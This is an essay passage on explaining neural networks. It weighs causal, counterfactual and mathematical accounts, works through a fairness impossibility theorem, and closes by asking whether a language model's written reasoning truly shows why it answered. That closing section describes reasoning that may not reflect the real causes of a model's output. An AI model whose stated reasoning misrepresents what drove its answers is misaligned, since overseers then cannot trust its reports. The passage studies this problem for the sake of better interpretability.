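- We can deduce a classification from the weights, the architecture and the numbers that make up the image.
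- We can explain the network's accuracy statistically, by its training procedure and data.
- We can trace the signals from node to node as a causal process.
- We can describe the nodes and layers as the parts of a mechanism, and what they do as its activities.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. If a magnet explains why a steel ball rolled across a table, adding the friction and the exact distances only makes the explanation longer. They accept that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand, and they use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that people can understand more easily.

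Páez says in *Axe the X in XAI* that none of the four accounts applies. A list of weights describes one particular artefact, so it lacks the generality of a law of nature. Nodes exchange numbers, not energy, so saying that one causes another to change is only an analogy. No one can verify which weights produced an answer, since many different settings would make the same predictions.

Páez seems right about laws. His objection about verification applies only to outsiders, because a developer can open the file and read which setting the computer used. His objection about causes is also weak. He says that the same program uses different physical parts of a computer on different runs, but the pressure in a balloon can burst it even though that pressure comes from different molecules at different moments. Likewise, a model stopped solving problems when researchers overwrote eight rows of its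 weights with noise.

Grimsley argues in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* that causal accounts of deep networks fail because the nodes are too entangled for anyone to intervene on one cleanly. But Woodward allows the effects of an intervention to spread through later nodes, as long as they reach the output only through the node we set. Activation patching meets that condition for single components, though it needs care when one component compensates for another.

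Neither side of the main dispute builds on Woodward's account. Erasmus and colleagues think it brings in practical considerations that shouldn't decide whether something is explainable, while Páez calls counterfactual accounts a more natural choice for networks but sees problems with them too. He prefers to talk about understanding, which people demonstrate by using a system successfully, for instance by working out what would happen if certain things changed, which is very close to Woodward's test. Both sides would agree that the developer who has stored all the arithmetic behind the faulty financial summary doesn't understand the mistake, and would disagree only over whether he has an explanation.

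### Mathematical explanation

Buijsman has another reason for avoiding talk of causes. He argues that software is abstract because the same program can run on many machines, and that a trained network is a mathematical function, which doesn't cause anything. He keeps the what-if questions but says the answers show what depends on what.

The flagpole example raises a problem for this view too, because mathematical relations often run both ways. For example, researchers can sometimes work out a network's training data from the finished network, but the network doesn't explain the data. Buijsman answers that any computer has to carry out the steps in a certain order, so later values depend on earlier ones. For explanations of particular outputs, the dispute then looks largely verbal, since researchers would do the same experiments and reach the same answers whichever word they used.

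Mathematics has a stronger claim when it explains why something is impossible. A mother who has 23 strawberries can't share them equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not a multiple of 3. No detail of how she hands them out is the reason for her failure. Buijsman's best example for AI is a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues about fairness. Suppose a test estimates each person's probability of carrying a disease, which half of women and a fifth of men carry. We might want it to meet three conditions:

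1. The average estimate for each sex matches the share who carry the disease.
2. Carriers get the same average estimate whether they are women or men.
3. So do people who are not carriers.

Say that carriers get 0.8 on average and everyone else gets 0.2. The average for women is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is correct. The average for men is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is far too high. Other numbers don't help. If carriers get x, non-carriers get y, and a share p of a group carries the disease, the first condition requires

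px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p(1 − x + y).

The left side of the second equation is the same for both sexes, but p is not. The equation can hold for both only if y is 0 and x is 1, which would make the test perfect.

The theorem explains why an engineer who has tried one architecture after another has never met all three conditions. No change to the weights, the data or the training algorithm would have helped, so none of them caused her failure. This is a real explanation, but it isn't just a less detailed causal one. The conflict would disappear if the disease were equally common in both sexes, but no one could change the theorem itself.

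Similarly, the theorem on agents that enlarge their hypothesis space shows that no agent of a certain kind can have a particular guarantee. Such explanations have the advantage that they still hold after any update. But they apply equally to simple formulas and to systems that rewrite themselves, and they leave out what distinguishes one system from another. If a particular test overestimates men's risk instead of treating male and female carriers differently, that is because of how its developers built it.

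Some mathematical theories also make causal claims. Buijsman discusses one about why large networks don't simply memorise their training data. According to this theory, networks first store a great deal of information about the inputs during training, then discard what they don't need for prediction. He counts this as a mathematical constraint, but adds that networks would memorise more if the second phase did not happen. Researchers could test this causal claim by trying to prevent that phase.

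### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reason can justify an answer without having produced it, so reading this reasoning may not reveal why the model gave that answer. Reading it is still the obvious approach because, as a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, when we ask someone why she gave an answer, we want her reasons rather than a report on how her neurons were firing.

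Grimsley describes an extreme case. Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded people playing Frogger, pausing the game occasionally to ask them to explain a recent move. They used the replies to train a network to comment on the moves of a second network, which was playing the game. The comments sounded natural, but they reflected what people had said in similar situations, and they would have been just as convincing if the playing network had moved for completely different reasons. The language model's account of how it added 36 and 59 had the same weakness.

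Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, because the model reads it as part of its input. Smolin and Wilder measured the size of this effect in Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked it for a probability several times after each piece. Differences between the pieces accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. Since the pieces differed only by chance, this is good evidence that the text affects the answer.

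Evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its answer is weaker evidence that the stated reasons do. Suppose a model writes that a Werewolf player seems suspicious because she changed her vote, and then gives a high probability that she is the werewolf. The change of vote may have mattered, or the suspicious tone of the reasoning may have been enough. To find out, a researcher could edit the reasoning to say that she kept her vote, leave the tone unchanged, and ask for the probability again.

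Editing the model's written reasoning can't reveal a cause that the model never wrote down. If the player's name had influenced the answer, the reasoning might not mention it. The researcher would then have to think of changing the name in the record of the game or look for its influence inside the network.
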